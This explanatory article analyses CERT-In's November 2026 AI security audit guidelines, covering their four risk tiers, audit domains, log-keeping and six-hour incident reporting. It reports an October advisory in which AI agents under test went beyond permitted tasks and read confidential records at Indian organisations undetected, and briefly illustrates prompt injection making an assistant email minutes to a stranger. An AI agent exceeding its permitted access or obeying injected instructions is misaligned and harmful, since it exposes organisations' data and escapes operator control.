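# The four risk tiers in CERT-In's November 2026 AI security audit guidelines

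## CERT-In, security audits and the rules before November 2026

On 4 November 2026 the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), India's national cybersecurity agency, issued guidelines for auditing the security of AI systems that organisations use in their work. The guidelines cover government bodies and private companies in every sector. They place each system in one of four risk tiers (low, moderate, high or critical), depending on factors such as how much it decides on its own and how sensitive its data are. Some duties apply in all four tiers. Organisations with high-risk or critical systems must meet extra requirements, and small firms and startups are not exempt from these.

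CERT-In's *Advisories* page lists the document as *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Security Auditing Guidelines*. The provisions described here come from press reports, chiefly Business Standard's *Cert-In calls for AI security audits, six-hour incident reporting by firms* (2026) and Hindustan Times' *Cert-In issues AI security audit guidelines, sets 4-tier risk framework* (2026). India already had a system of yearly security audits when the guidelines appeared, which CERT-In had set out at length in July 2025. The agency had included AI in that system but had not explained how to audit an AI system.

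### The agency

CERT-In operates under the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology. The government appointed it in October 2009 as the national agency for cyber incidents under section 70B of the Information Technology Act, 2000. It collects and analyses information about attacks, issues alerts, coordinates responses to incidents, and publishes advisories and guidelines. An advisory usually describes a current threat and recommends countermeasures, while guidelines explain how to do something, such as conduct an audit. According to *CERT-In* (2026), an overview from the government's Press Information Bureau, the agency handled more than 2.9 million incidents in 2025 and issued 1,530 alerts and 65 advisories.

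CERT-In approves and lists firms to carry out the audits it expects of organisations, a process known in India as empanelment, and organisations choose from the list. The Press Information Bureau put the number of empanelled auditors at 231 in January 2026. Most of their audits in 2025 were in banking and finance, power and energy, and transport. CERT-In can join an audit team to check the quality of its work, and it can warn, suspend or remove a firm that audits badly.

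### How a security audit works

CERT-In's *Comprehensive Cyber Security Audit Policy Guidelines* (2025), hereafter the 2025 audit guidelines, define a security audit as a systematic, independent assessment of whether an organisation's safeguards, policies and procedures protect its systems and data. The organisation being audited, called the auditee, commissions the audit, and CERT-In holds it responsible for the whole process. It must draw up the scope from an inventory of its hardware and software, select the auditor, give the auditor access, and ensure that the problems found are fixed. It may hire outside experts to help, but it may not transfer this responsibility unless a regulator or the government has ordered otherwise.

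An auditor paid by the organisation it audits has a reason to be lenient. To limit this, CERT-In says that payment should not depend on what the auditor finds or on whether it declares the problems solved. Under the guidelines, a firm that audits safeguards it installed has a conflict of interest, which it must disclose and manage. Auditors who are pressured should report it to CERT-In. They must also send the agency information about each audit within five days of finishing it.

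Auditors gather evidence by reading policies and configuration records, examining logs (automatic records of what happened on a system), and testing the systems directly. In a penetration test, for instance, they try to exploit weaknesses to see how far an intruder could get. CERT-In discourages audits that consist only of running automated tools, because these can miss things that need a human check. It also advises the auditee to tell only a few key people about the testing, so that staff do not tighten security during the test and relax it afterwards. The auditor must document evidence of compliance as well as of failure, and the auditee should ask for that evidence as an appendix to the final report.

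The auditor gives each weakness two scores. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System rates severity from 0 to 10, which auditors translate into a grade such as low, medium, high or critical. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System estimates the probability that attackers will use the weakness. The auditor must tell the auditee about high and critical weaknesses as soon as it finds them.

The auditee must then repair the weaknesses. CERT-In sets no general deadline, but it says the auditee should make repairs "at the earliest" and the audit report should set timelines according to severity. If the organisation would rather accept a weakness than fix it, its head must authorise that decision. The auditor issues the final report only after a follow-up audit to verify the repairs. Anything still unresolved at the next audit goes into the new report as a repeat observation.

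CERT-In states that the auditor is responsible only for the state of security at the time of the audit, and it advises developers not to change an application's code once it has its audit certificate. That advice is workable for a payroll website but harder to follow for an AI system whose owner retrains it every few weeks.

### What the 2025 audit guidelines left unsaid about AI

Under the 2025 audit guidelines, public and private sector organisations should undergo a comprehensive audit at least once a year. Sector regulators can demand more frequent audits. A major change to a system, such as a migration to new technology, calls for a separate audit, but a minor change does not. Every audit must also check compliance with CERT-In's directions of April 2022, which set the six-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

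The document's 69 pages mention AI only in two entries of a list of 26 audit types. One is "Artificial Intelligence (AI) System Audits", which CERT-In describes as evaluating AI systems for security, ethical alignment, transparency, data integrity and resistance to adversarial manipulation (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave). The other covers audits of bills of materials, which are inventories of a product's components, including AI bills of materials. An auditor can use such an inventory to trace third-party components with known flaws.

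This probably did not make AI audits a yearly duty. CERT-In introduces the list as audits that "may be carried out". In the same passage it expects the yearly audit to cover all aspects of an organisation's information and communication technology, which surely includes AI systems. Yet its list of what an audit's scope should include covers applications, networks, industrial control systems, cloud services, databases and code, but does not mention AI. An organisation that had the website around its chatbot audited every year, but never the model behind it, could reasonably have argued that it had followed the text.

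An organisation that did want its AI model audited would have found little guidance on how to do it. CERT-In points auditors to particular testing standards for web applications, mobile applications and cloud services, but it names none written specifically for AI and gives no criterion for judging "ethical alignment". The scoring rules are also awkward to apply to AI models. Auditors must match each weakness to public catalogues of software flaws, which works well for a known fault in a widely used program. But if a company trains a model on its own data, and the model reveals some of that data when a user phrases a request in a certain way, the weakness is unlikely to have its own entry in a catalogue of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities.

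The rules also left unclear who was responsible for auditing bought-in AI. When an organisation's website sits on another company's server, CERT-In makes the server's owner responsible for getting the server audited, and the website's owner responsible for getting the site's software and data audited. Many organisations similarly pay for access to an AI model that an outside provider runs. The 2025 audit guidelines require every audit to assess risks from suppliers, but they don't divide responsibility for models in this way. CERT-In also did not say whether retraining a model or replacing it with a newer version counts as a major change.

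The 2025 rules did not grade AI systems by risk, which is their most important omission for the November 2026 guidelines. Auditees had to identify their own critical applications and databases and make sure the audit covered them, but CERT-In gave no test for deciding whether an AI system was critical. The severity grades have names similar to those of the later tiers, but they rate flaws that an auditor has found, while a risk tier applies to a whole system. A tool that suggests meeting times and a model that decides on loan applications came under the same one-line entry, and the rules did not require a closer look at the loan model.

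### CERT-In's AI documents in 2026

In 2026 CERT-In published several documents on AI, most of them about attackers who use it. On 26 April it issued an advisory called "Defending Against Frontier AI-Driven Cyber Risks", where frontier AI means the most capable models of the day. That July Jitin Prasada, the junior minister for electronics and information technology, warned the lower house of parliament that AI makes attacks cheaper and faster to mount and fraudulent messages harder to recognise (ANI, *India's Cybersecurity Measures Against AI Threats*, 2026).

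CERT-In (2026) issued a longer document, dated 25 May, on defending digital infrastructure against AI-assisted attacks. In this blueprint, it told organisations that they could no longer rely on periodic assessments alone, because attackers were exploiting weaknesses sooner after their discovery. JSA (2026), an Indian law firm, noted that the blueprint also encourages continuous audits by empanelled auditors, in line with the 2025 audit guidelines.

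On 10 June CERT-In issued its *Guidelines regarding AI-Accelerated Vulnerability Protection and Response Requirements* (2026) for manufacturers and technology vendors. According to Prasada, they require vendors to use AI-assisted security testing, monitor their products continuously, and have arrangements for issuing fixes and responding to incidents.

The October advisory differed in that it dealt with intrusions that had already happened. CERT-In's *AI Agents as Attack Vectors* (2026), dated 15 October and rated critical, describes attacks by AI agents, which are programs that plan their own work, issue commands and act on the internet over long periods. Some belonged to AI companies that were testing them. These agents went beyond their permitted tasks, reached the live systems of Indian organisations, and read business records that included personal and confidential material. The companies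 discovered this in internal reviews and voluntarily reported it to CERT-In.

Criminals ran the other agents, using freely available tools to break into Indian organisations for money. In that campaign, the time between first entry and final damage fell from days to a few hours. Victims who made only partial repairs suffered a second, larger attack within days, which is a practical reason for the follow-up audits CERT-In had asked for in 2025. Hindustan Times' *The two kinds of AI attacker CERT-In flagged* (2026) stressed that both kinds of agent got in through old, well-known security gaps.

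Perhaps the most troubling part was that few of the victims knew. Business Standard's *Cert-In advisory on AI calls for tighter cybersecurity controls* (2026) reported that most of the companies were unaware of the breach. CERT-In went further, stating that none of the affected organisations had detected the access in the cases that AI companies disclosed.

### Stated reasons and likely ones

The guidelines for AI audits followed twenty days later. In a statement quoted by Business Standard, CERT-In said it issued them because ethical principles and "conventional cybersecurity controls" are not enough to govern AI. It said effective assurance also requires accountability within the organisation, technical testing, control over data and models, continuous monitoring, human oversight, an incident plan and third-party assurance. CERT-In did not mention a particular incident in the statement.

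The November guidelines are a poor match for the October intrusions, although the timing suggests a response to them. The agents in the advisory came from outside, so an audit of the victims' own AI systems would not have covered them. CERT-In itself described the weaknesses they exploited as conventional, the sort that an ordinary audit under the 2025 rules should find. Nobody at the affected organisations had noticed the intruders, so continuous monitoring is the one item in CERT-In's statement that is directly relevant to the October cases. However, CERT-In had been urging organisations to move beyond periodic checks since May.

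Business Today's *eMudhra, PHP security scare* (2026) reported on 23 October that officials planned a high-level review and an audit after security incidents involving eMudhra, a company that issues digital certificates, and PHP, a programming language common on websites. A senior official said the incidents had exposed weak preparation among Indian enterprises, especially smaller ones. The incidents may have hastened the new guidelines, or may be unrelated to them.

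In its 2025 audit guidelines, CERT-In told auditors to evaluate AI systems but gave them methods designed for networks, websites and databases. That gap explains the new document at least as well as anything that happened in October. CERT-In's criticism of conventional controls also applies to its own 2025 guidelines.

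## The four tiers and how a system is placed in one

Business Standard reported four factors that decide whether an AI system is low, moderate, high or critical risk under the November 2026 guidelines: how severe the harm could be; how autonomously the system makes decisions; how sensitive, large and exposed its data is; and whether the effects can be reversed. It wrote that the factors "include" these four, so CERT-In may use others.

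The reported provisions do not define the individual tiers or give examples of systems in each. CERT-In seems to sort systems by their properties, whereas the EU's AI Act lists many high-risk uses by name. Readers of the press coverage can tell which questions to ask about a system, but not which answers would make it high risk instead of moderate.

### Potential harm and past incidents

Business Standard reports that the first factor is the severity of "the AI-related security incident", and that the relevant data are those the incident affected. CERT-In very probably means the severity of the harm that an incident could cause, since all AI systems need a tier and a newly installed one has had no incidents. Read literally, the wording would give a system its tier only after something had gone wrong with it. A power company would learn that its grid controller was critical only after the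 controller failed, too late for the closer audits that might have prevented the failure.

The newspaper may have merged two scales, one for systems and one for incidents. Organisations must report AI incidents to CERT-In within six hours, and the agency needs some way to pick out the urgent reports, so the guidelines could also grade incidents. Past incidents are still useful evidence about a system. If a company's chatbot has already shown one customer's records to another, the company can hardly dismiss a further leak as unlikely.

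Another sentence in the same article seems to reverse cause and effect. It describes the risk tier as "assigned on the basis of" the depth, frequency and independence of the audit, the extent of documentation, the level of human oversight, and the applicable monitoring and reporting requirements. If so, a company might lower its tier by ordering a shallower audit from a less independent auditor. The process would also be circular, because the requirements that apply to a system depend on its tier. The tier almost certainly comes first and determines how deep, frequent and independent the audit must be. Hindustan Times likewise described the stricter requirements as applying to high-risk and critical systems, which suggests that the tier is assigned first.

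CERT-In wants audits to cover the same nine domains in every tier, so the auditor of a low-risk system still has to look at bias and explainability, though presumably more briefly.

### A system's tier and a flaw's severity

A system's tier is different from the severity ratings that auditors give to individual flaws under CERT-In's 2025 audit guidelines, though the two are easy to confuse. The system has its tier before the auditor arrives. Severity ratings are given during the audit, and each one lapses once the auditee has repaired the flaw. A power-grid controller with no known flaws can still be a critical system because of what could happen if an attacker found one.

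A flaw's severity rating can be high even when the system's risk tier is low, and vice versa. If anyone on the internet can log in to a company's meeting-notes assistant without a password, that could well be a critical flaw in a low-risk system. An outdated setting in the grid controller that is very hard to exploit would be a low-severity flaw in a critical system. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System allows optional adjustments for the importance of the affected system, so the two ratings can overlap, but CERT-In's 2025 description of the scoring system mentions only the characteristics of the flaw.

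Flaw ratings help the auditee decide what to repair first. According to the law firm Khaitan & Co (2026), CERT-In's May 2026 blueprint recommends that organisations address flaws that attackers are known to exploit in internet-facing systems within 12 hours, critical flaws exposed to the outside within one day, and high-severity flaws within five days.

These deadlines depend on the flaw and its exposure. The owner of the meeting-notes assistant would have at most a day to fix the login, even though the assistant's tier was low. The tier affects how thoroughly and how often an auditor looks for such flaws.

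### What raises or lowers a system's risk

Severity of harm is probably the most important factor. A meeting-notes assistant that fails produces bad minutes, while a failure in a hospital triage tool, which ranks patients by urgency, may leave a person having a heart attack in the waiting room. A system should score higher if its failure could injure people or cut off an essential service, or if it puts many people at risk.

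It is less clear whose harm counts. In 2025, CERT-In defined a threat as something that could harm "a system, organization, or its assets", which leaves out applicants, patients and customers. If a lender's model wrongly rejected ten thousand creditworthy people, the lender would lose some business, and the harm might look modest by that definition. Yet the nine audit domains cover bias and fairness, and unfair treatment mostly hurts people outside the organisation. It would be strange to audit every system for such harm but ignore it when assigning tiers.

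It is also unclear whether severity covers ordinary mistakes or only attacks. A triage tool can misjudge a patient because somebody tampered with it, or because its developers trained it on too few cases of a rare disease. The patient suffers equally in both cases, but only the tampering is clearly a security incident.

Autonomy is how much a system does without a person. Tools that only draft or suggest are the least autonomous. Systems that act after a person approves are more autonomous, followed by systems that act by themselves while a person watches. Systems that act too fast for anyone to step in are the most autonomous. Permissions matter as much as the model does, since a model that answers questions about invoices becomes far more autonomous once its owner lets it pay them. But autonomy alone is a poor guide to danger. An email spam filter makes thousands of decisions a day without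 human approval, and an error usually just puts a message in the wrong folder.

The data factor combines sensitivity, scale and exposure, and a system often rates high on one but low on another. A research hospital may keep a few hundred very sensitive psychiatric records on a computer with no internet connection, where outsiders can barely reach them. A retailer's public chatbot may draw on millions of order histories that are less sensitive but much easier to reach. The reported provisions do not indicate which system should score higher.

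CERT-In has treated scale as a reason for closer attention before. According to Mondaq's *The New CERT-In Audit Guidelines*, the 2025 guidelines said organisations should award two- to three-year audit contracts for applications that are critical or have "high user reach", so that audits can be continuous.

An organisation should score a system on all the data it can reach, not just the data used to train its model. The training data may be harmless, but if the product built around the model can search every employee's mailbox, an attacker who took over that product would get the mailboxes.

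Business Standard described the last factor as the possibility of reversing or recovering the data. Read narrowly, the factor covers only whether data can be restored, for example from a backup. A backup can restore deleted records, but it cannot make leaked records secret again. Effects beyond the data vary even more, since a bank can reconsider a refused loan but may never recover a payment to a fraudster. On the narrow reading, a grid controller might score low because its operator can restore the settings in minutes, even if the blackout has already damaged equipment and put patients on ventilators at risk. A wider reading, which covers whether the system's effects can be reversed, fits a scheme about harm better, although the reported wording does not establish it. Built-in delays, such as holding each payment for a day so that staff have time to cancel it, should lower the score.

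These factors mostly leave out likelihood. CERT-In's 2025 definition of risk combines the probability that a threat will exploit a weakness with the impact if it does. Of the reported factors, exposure bears most directly on probability, because attackers can reach exposed data more easily. The others mainly describe how bad the outcome would be. A power company therefore probably cannot move its grid controller out of the critical tier by defending it well. The tier determines how closely a system is audited, so it seems right not to base it on defences that the audit has yet to test.

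An organisation's sector and size also appear to matter little. A chatbot for the canteen menu is not high risk just because a bank runs it. A startup with few customers may score lower on data scale, but if its system is still high risk, the startup has the same duties as a large company.

### Who classifies, and what receives a tier

It is unclear who assigns a system's tier. The tier must be assigned before the audit starts, because it determines what sort of audit the system needs. The auditee seems the likely choice, since it already draws up the scope of its audits under the 2025 audit guidelines. CERT-In could hardly classify every AI system in India by itself. Sector regulators could assign tiers to common uses such as lending, but no reported provision gives that role to them or to the auditee.

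An auditee that grades its own systems has a reason to grade them low, because a higher tier means more requirements and probably a larger bill. The auditor could check this, since every AI audit covers governance and accountability, by asking why each system was placed in its tier. If the auditor concludes that a system in the moderate tier is high risk, it is unclear whether the auditor could change the tier or would have to finish the lighter audit that the auditee ordered and record its disagreement.

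The tiers almost certainly apply to individual AI systems, although Business Standard at one point refers to "the risk tier for companies". The same article reports that all AI systems need a classification, and Hindustan Times also wrote of high-risk and critical systems. A single tier for each company would work badly, because a bank would have to audit its meeting-notes assistant and its loan model equally thoroughly.

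Deciding where one system ends and the next begins is harder. A hospital could present its triage tool as one system, or as two separate programs, one that reads medical records but makes no decisions and another that ranks patients but stores no data. Each program would look safer than the whole tool. The better approach is to define the system as every part the product needs to do its job, but an auditee seeking a lower tier would have reason to prefer the split.

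### Combining the factors

The reported provisions do not include a method for combining several factors into one tier, and the choice of method can change the result. Suppose an organisation scores each factor from 1 (low) to 4 (critical). It could use the highest of the four scores as the tier, or average them and round to the nearest whole number. The table applies both rules to four imaginary systems. The scores and rules are illustrative and do not come from CERT-In.

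| System | Severity | Autonomy | Data | Irreversibility | Tier by highest score | Tier by rounded average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting-notes assistant | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Moderate (2) | Low (1.25) |
| Loan-approval model | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | High (3) | High (2.75) |
| Hospital triage tool | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3 | Critical (4) | High (3.25) |
| Power-grid controller | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 | Critical (4) | High (3.25) |

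The assistant scores 2 on data because it processes internal conversations. The loan model decides most applications itself and uses financial records, but a rejected applicant can ask the bank to reconsider. The triage tool scores 2 on autonomy because nurses make the final decision, but the health records it uses are among the most sensitive kinds of data. The grid controller handles technical readings and almost no personal data, but it acts within seconds and its mistakes could black out a city.

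The two rules give the same tier only for the loan model. Under either rule, the triage tool and the grid controller fall in the upper tiers, so they would have to meet some of the additional requirements. Whether they count as critical depends on which rule is used.

Averaging keeps the grid controller out of the critical tier because its low data score offsets the other three. If the operator began to store some customer records and the data score rose to 2, the average would reach 3.5 and round up to critical. This rule is hard to defend, because the controller can already cut off a city's electricity and the lack of personal data would do nothing to limit the blackout.

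Taking the highest score avoids this problem but puts too many systems in the top tier. The spam filter might score 1 on severity, 4 on autonomy, 2 on data and 1 on irreversibility. The highest-score rule would make it critical, the same tier as the grid controller. Its average score is 2, or moderate, which seems more accurate.

Four factors with four possible scores give 256 combinations. The highest-score rule makes a system critical if any factor scores 4, which happens in 175 of them. Averaging, with halves rounded up, makes a system critical only if it has at least 14 points out of 16, which happens in 15. Real systems are not spread evenly over the combinations, and most office software would surely score low. Even so, if every critical system required an unusually deep or frequent audit, the highest-score rule could create more work than India's empanelled auditors could do well.

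Averages also depend on how one counts the factors. Sensitivity, scale and exposure could be one factor or three. If they count as three, and each receives the data score from the table, there are six scores to average. The triage tool's average then rises to 3.5, and the grid controller's falls to 2.5. With halves rounded up, the triage tool is critical and the controller is high. With halves rounded down, the triage tool is high and the controller is moderate, which would take it out of the upper tiers. An organisation could therefore change a system's tier by counting or rounding differently, without changing the system.

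A third method would let severity set the tier and allow the other factors to move it by one step at most. The spam filter would then be low or moderate. The grid controller would start at critical and could stay there despite its low data score. This fits intuition better than either of the simple rules, but the tier would depend almost entirely on the severity score, which is difficult to estimate and tempting for an auditee to understate. CERT-In may instead have left the decision to judgement, in which case two hospitals could put the same triage tool in different tiers.

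### One model in two products

Products that share a model also complicate placement. Suppose a software company builds both the meeting-notes assistant and the hospital triage tool on the same language model. On the reported factors, each product should be assessed separately, because the severity of harm, the permissions and the data all depend on the use. If the tier belonged to the model instead, the assistant and every other product built on that model, including a lot of ordinary office software, would become critical systems because the triage tool is one.

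But if both products use the same running copy of the model, an attacker who tampers with it through the weakly guarded assistant also changes how the hospital ranks its patients. A sensible solution would be to audit shared parts as deeply as the riskiest product requires, and the other parts according to each product's own tier. One audit of the model could then serve both products.

This is harder when an outside provider runs the model. The company selling the assistant may not know that hospitals also use the model, and only the provider could give an auditor proper access to it. The reported provisions, like the 2025 audit guidelines, do not clearly divide responsibility for bought-in models.

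### The reviewer who approves nearly everything

Many organisations have a person review an AI system's output before it takes effect, which should lower the system's autonomy score. Whether it does depends on how the person reviews the output. For example, the score may not fall if a bank requires a loan officer to confirm each of the model's recommendations and the officer confirms 99 out of 100.

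The approval rate alone doesn't show whether the officer's review is effective. An officer who approves 99 of 100 recommendations may have caught the model's only mistake, or may be willing to approve almost anything. In the second case, the model is making the decisions and the bank should score its autonomy accordingly. An auditor could test this by inserting deliberately bad recommendations and counting how many the officer rejects. The auditor could also check the officer's workload. An officer who clears 300 applications in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each, hardly enough to read an applicant's file.

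The effect on the tier again depends on how the scores are combined. If the review turns out to be a formality and the loan model's autonomy rises from 3 to 4, the model moves from high to critical under the highest-score rule but stays in the high tier under averaging, because its average only rises to 3. If nurses follow the triage tool's rankings too readily and its autonomy rises from 2 to 3, its average reaches 3.5 and the tool becomes critical under averaging, as it already was under the highest-score rule.

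Another problem is that the tier appears to determine how much human oversight a system needs, but oversight also reduces autonomy, which is one of the reported factors used to set the tier. A bank could find that its loan model is high risk, add the required reviewer, and then argue that the reviewer makes the model moderate risk. If the moderate tier did not require a reviewer, the bank could then remove the reviewer, which would return the model to the high tier.

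Auditors in other fields avoid such loops by distinguishing inherent risk, the risk before any safeguards, from residual risk, the risk that remains with safeguards in place. If CERT-In's tiers measure inherent risk, the bank has to score the model as though the reviewer were absent. That may be too strict for a system that technically cannot act alone, such as a triage tool that displays a list but cannot move a patient up the queue. A reasonable compromise would be to count limits built into the system but not checks that depend on staff being careful.

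### When a tier should change

No reported provision specifies when an organisation must reconsider a system's tier. The nearest precedent is the 2025 rule that requires a separate audit for major changes to a system but not for minor ones. That rule would work poorly for tiers, because a technically minor change can greatly increase the harm a system could do. For example, the meeting-notes assistant might only write summaries until an administrator ticks a box that lets it send emails on behalf of staff, after which it can make promises to customers. Moving the assistant to a different cloud provider would be a far larger technical project but might not change its tier.

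The better test is whether any of the factors has changed. New permissions affect autonomy, and a connection to another database affects the data score. A new use can affect every factor, for instance if a clinic bought an assistant for staff meetings and starts using it to record consultations. Retraining is harder to judge. If a bank retrains its loan model every month on recent applications, the model's use, permissions and kind of data stay the same, so its tier can probably stay the same even if the new version needs fresh testing.

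Some changes happen too gradually to trigger a review. A chatbot may grow from a thousand users to a million without a single major update. The yearly audit that CERT-In already expects would be a good time to check the tier, though a system can grow a lot in a year. Continuous monitoring could catch the change sooner if organisations tracked user numbers and permissions as well as attacks.

If a system moves up a tier between audits, it is also unclear whether the organisation must order a deeper audit at once or can wait for the next one. If the clinic waited, it could spend most of a year recording patients with a tool that an auditor had examined only for taking meeting minutes.

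## Duties that apply in every tier

A company that puts its meeting-notes assistant in the low tier must still audit it, keep records of how it works, and report security incidents to CERT-In within six hours. The tier affects the depth of the audit and how strict the monitoring and reporting are, but Business Standard reported no exceptions for the lower tiers. The reporting deadline and the basic rules on logs date from 2022, while the nine audit domains and the duty to trace changes to an AI system are newer.

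### The nine audit domains

Press reports name six of the nine domains, if data quality and data privacy count as one. They do not give CERT-In's criteria for judging a system in each domain, so the table lists checks that auditors of AI systems commonly make.

| Domain | What an auditor would normally check |
|---|---|
| Governance and accountability | Whether a named person answers for the system, and who approved its use |
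| Data lifecycle | Where the data comes from, who can reach it, and when the organisation deletes it |
| Data quality and data privacy | Whether the data is accurate and suits the task, and whether the organisation may lawfully use any personal information in it |
| AI model risk management | Whether the organisation knows how the model can fail or be attacked, and tests it again after changes |
| Bias and fairness | Whether the system makes more mistakes about some groups of people than others |
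| Explainability | Whether staff can explain an output well enough for the person affected to challenge it |

The other three domains probably come from CERT-In's statement about what effective assurance requires. It mentions five things that don't clearly belong to any of the six named domains: technical testing, continuous monitoring, human oversight, incident response and third-party assurance. CERT-In may have combined some of these to get three.

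Several of the domains go beyond security in the usual sense, even for a simple office tool. The notes assistant might transcribe some accents badly and garble those employees' remarks in the minutes. An auditor could check for this by comparing error rates on recordings of different speakers. To test explainability, the auditor could pick a line in the minutes and ask staff to find the part of the recording it came from. A firm that specialises in breaking into networks may have nobody who has done this kind of work.

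The number of audits could also be a burden. A company with 20 small AI tools would have to cover 180 combinations of tool and domain. Some of the work would overlap, since the same manager may be accountable for all 20 tools, but each tool could have its own data and biases.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has published guidelines for a narrower audit, *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026). They are for organisations that use AI services and are responsible for controlling the risks internally. Under them, an auditor would presumably examine how the company set up the notes assistant and who can use it, and leave the training of the model to an audit of the provider. It is unclear whether CERT-In would accept this division.

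### Logs, clocks and traceable changes

Organisations that conduct AI security audits must keep logs for 180 days and synchronise the clocks of all their AI components. Business Standard says the purpose is "forensic readiness", or having evidence ready in case of an investigation. Companies must also keep their training data, settings, prompts and system changes traceable and independently verifiable "throughout the AI lifecycle".

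Suppose a bank's loan model rejects an application at 10:15 on 3 March, and the applicant complains in May that she earns more than enough. The decision log shows that the model received her correct monthly income of 60,000 rupees. It also shows which version of the bank's standing instructions the model was using. According to the change log, an engineer had edited those instructions at 9:40 that morning so that the model would treat all incomes as annual. The model had therefore assessed her on a twelfth of her real salary.

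The investigator can check this by running the application again with the old instructions, preferably several times, because some models give different answers to the same input. If the model now approves the loan, the edit is very likely the cause of the rejection, and the bank should review every application it processed after 9:40. Accurate clocks matter because the edit and the decision were only 35 minutes apart. If the server that recorded the edit ran an hour fast, the edit would appear to be from 10:40, after the rejection, and the investigator might rule it out.

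If she had complained in October, the bank could already have deleted the logs. A yearly audit has the same problem, since a company that keeps logs only for the minimum period can show the auditor about half a year of activity. A model may also be in use for years, and nobody can trace its training data "throughout the AI lifecycle" if the records are deleted after six months. The two rules are compatible if the 180 days apply to logs of daily activity, and the company keeps records of how it built and changed the system for as long as the system exists.

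The word "prompts" is also ambiguous. It could mean the standing instructions a developer writes for a model, which fill a few pages and rarely change, or everything users type. Under the wider reading, the company behind the notes assistant might have to keep six months of private conversations, and that archive would be a more attractive target for thieves than the assistant itself. The narrower reading would protect privacy better, but the logs might then lack the message an attacker used to trick the system.

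Independent verification presumably means that someone other than the team running the system can confirm that the records are genuine. One common method uses a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents. The company gives an outside party the hash of each version of its instructions. If an engineer later alters an old version to hide a mistake, its hash will no longer match the one the outside party holds.

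A CERT-In advisory of 20 November 2026 describes attacks that show why such checks are useful. The attackers changed business records, or the approval relationships that determine payments, and then let the victims' ordinary payment processes send the money. Such a payment can pass all the usual checks because the process is working properly. CERT-In blamed gaps in independent verification and in the review of changes to records. An attacker could exploit the loan model in the same way by editing its instructions, without changing the model.

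Tracing training data is much harder for a company that rents a model from an outside provider, since many providers keep their training data secret. Khaitan & Co noted that CERT-In's May 2026 blueprint recommends AI bills of materials, which are inventories for tracking components and validating where they came from. These would help a little, but an inventory that names a dataset does not let the customer inspect it. Read strictly, the traceability rule would be nearly impossible to meet for much of the AI that Indian companies use, so CERT-In will probably have to accept evidence from the provider or limit the rule to data the customer controls.

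### What counts as an AI security incident

Government and private bodies must report all "AI-related security incidents", but the press reports do not include CERT-In's definition of the term. The 2013 rules that govern the agency's work define a cyber security incident as a real or suspected event that breaches a security policy and results in unauthorised access, disruption, unauthorised use of a computer, or unauthorised changes to data. This definition is a reasonable starting point, though the November guidelines may well use a broader one.

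The 2013 definition of an incident covers theft of a model's files and tampering with its training data. It also clearly covers prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the AI system will read. For example, a document shared before a meeting might contain text that makes the notes assistant email confidential minutes to a stranger. If the assistant merely gets a date wrong, the error does not have to be reported to CERT-In.

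An AI agent that enters a database its owner never allowed it to use has gained unauthorised access, even if no attacker is involved and nobody told it to do so. CERT-In's October advisory covered such intrusions by agents under test.

The main gap in the six-hour reporting duty is harm from a badly trained model. If a bank's loan model rejects qualified applicants from one region because it learned from poor data, it may harm thousands of people without any security breach. The auditor should notice this when checking bias and fairness, but the bank would probably not have to report it within six hours.

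*AI Incident Reporting Framework for India*, a paper from the Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI) at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, argued that India's lack of a standard classification of AI risks made incident reporting "inefficient and unclear". The four tiers fill part of that gap. But they classify systems rather than incidents, so a company with a low-risk system still has to work out whether a strange output is an incident.

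### When the six hours start, and who reports

Under the 2022 Directions, the reporting deadline runs from when an organisation notices an incident or is told of it. Narayanan, Gupta and Sakarya (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, similarly describe a duty to report within six hours of discovery, in a list that appears to concern critical infrastructure. The November guidelines very likely work the same way, since a deadline that ran from the attack itself would often pass before anyone knew of the attack.

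Say the notes assistant leaks minutes on Monday and the security team finds out at 2 pm on Thursday. The company has until 8 pm that day to report the leak. But if a customer had emailed the help desk about it at 9 am on Wednesday, the deadline would arguably have passed at 3 pm that day, before the security team knew about it. Companies therefore need to train help-desk staff to recognise such messages and pass them on.

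A reporting deadline that starts when an incident is discovered favours careless organisations, because a company that never looks for incidents won't have any to report. The November guidelines also call for continuous monitoring, which is the natural remedy, though an organisation that doesn't want to find incidents could set up its monitoring poorly.

When an outside provider runs the model, an incident may affect several parties. In its published answers to questions about the 2022 Directions, CERT-In said that any entity that notices such an incident should report it. A provider that discovers a break-in would therefore have to report it, and so would its customers once the provider told them. CERT-In might receive hundreds of reports about one event, but that is better than each party assuming another has reported it.

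Some companies must also report incidents to their own regulator. Banks report to the Reserve Bank of India as well as to CERT-In, on similar timelines, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). The insurance regulator's 2023 guidelines already require insurers to monitor their systems continuously, keep logs, synchronise clocks and report incidents quickly to both the regulator and CERT-In. The November rules on logs and reporting should therefore require few changes from insurers.

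### What changed from the 2022 Directions

CERT-In issued its 2022 Directions under its statutory powers. According to Tsaaro, a consultancy, the Directions require organisations to report incidents within six hours, keep secure logs for 180 days and synchronise the clocks of their computer systems. The November guidelines repeat all three duties for AI, with the same time periods.

The 2022 Directions already required companies to report attacks or suspicious activity affecting systems related to artificial intelligence and machine learning. The November guidelines make this duty more prominent and may extend it to incidents without an attacker, depending on how CERT-In defines an incident.

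The log rules have changed more. The 2022 Directions covered logs from all of an organisation's computer systems, which would include the servers that run a model. But ordinary server logs record things like who logged in and which programs ran. The bank's investigator usually could not learn from them which instructions the loan model followed on 3 March. The traceability rule requires records that show this, and is probably the most expensive of the duties for a company with only low-risk systems.

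The 2022 Directions also required organisations to keep their logs within India, although CERT-In later said copies abroad were acceptable if the organisation could produce them when asked. No press report mentions a separate location rule for AI logs. A company that uses a model hosted overseas should therefore make sure its contract lets it obtain the provider's logs.

### Whether six hours is long enough

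Business groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce, objected to the six-hour deadline soon after CERT-In announced it in 2022 and asked for 72 hours. They argued that the shorter deadline would distract companies from understanding and repairing the damage. The objection is stronger for AI, because a failing model often keeps running and producing plausible outputs.

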